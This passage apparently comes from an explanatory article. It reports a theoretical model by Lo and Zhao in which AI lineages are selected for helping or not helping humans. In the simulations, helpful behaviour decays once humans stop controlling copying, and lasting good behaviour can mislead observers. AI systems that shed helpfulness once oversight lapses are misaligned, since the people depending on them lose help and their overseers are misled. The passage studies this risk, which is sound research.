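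All of this depends on assumptions that are hard to check. A mixture of helping and not helping protects a lineage only if its members act independently, so that in each cycle some help while others don't. Lo and Zhao also assume the effects of AI on the size of the human population instead of deriving them from a model of the economy, and they describe their thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

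Good behaviour can outlast the conditions that produced it, which could mislead observers. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which humans stopped controlling copying but still favoured helpful systems after failures. With 50 training cycles per human generation, the share of help stayed at 87 per cent or more through the first generation, but selection would eventually reduce it to between 20 and 48 per cent.

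If humans instead restored systems at random, the decline could be much faster. Suppose failures are rare and helping shrinks a lineage by 5 per cent per cycle relative to one that never helps. After one human generation, a lineage that always helps will have shrunk to about 8 per cent of its former relative size. A lineage that helped because it cared about people would decline just as fast.
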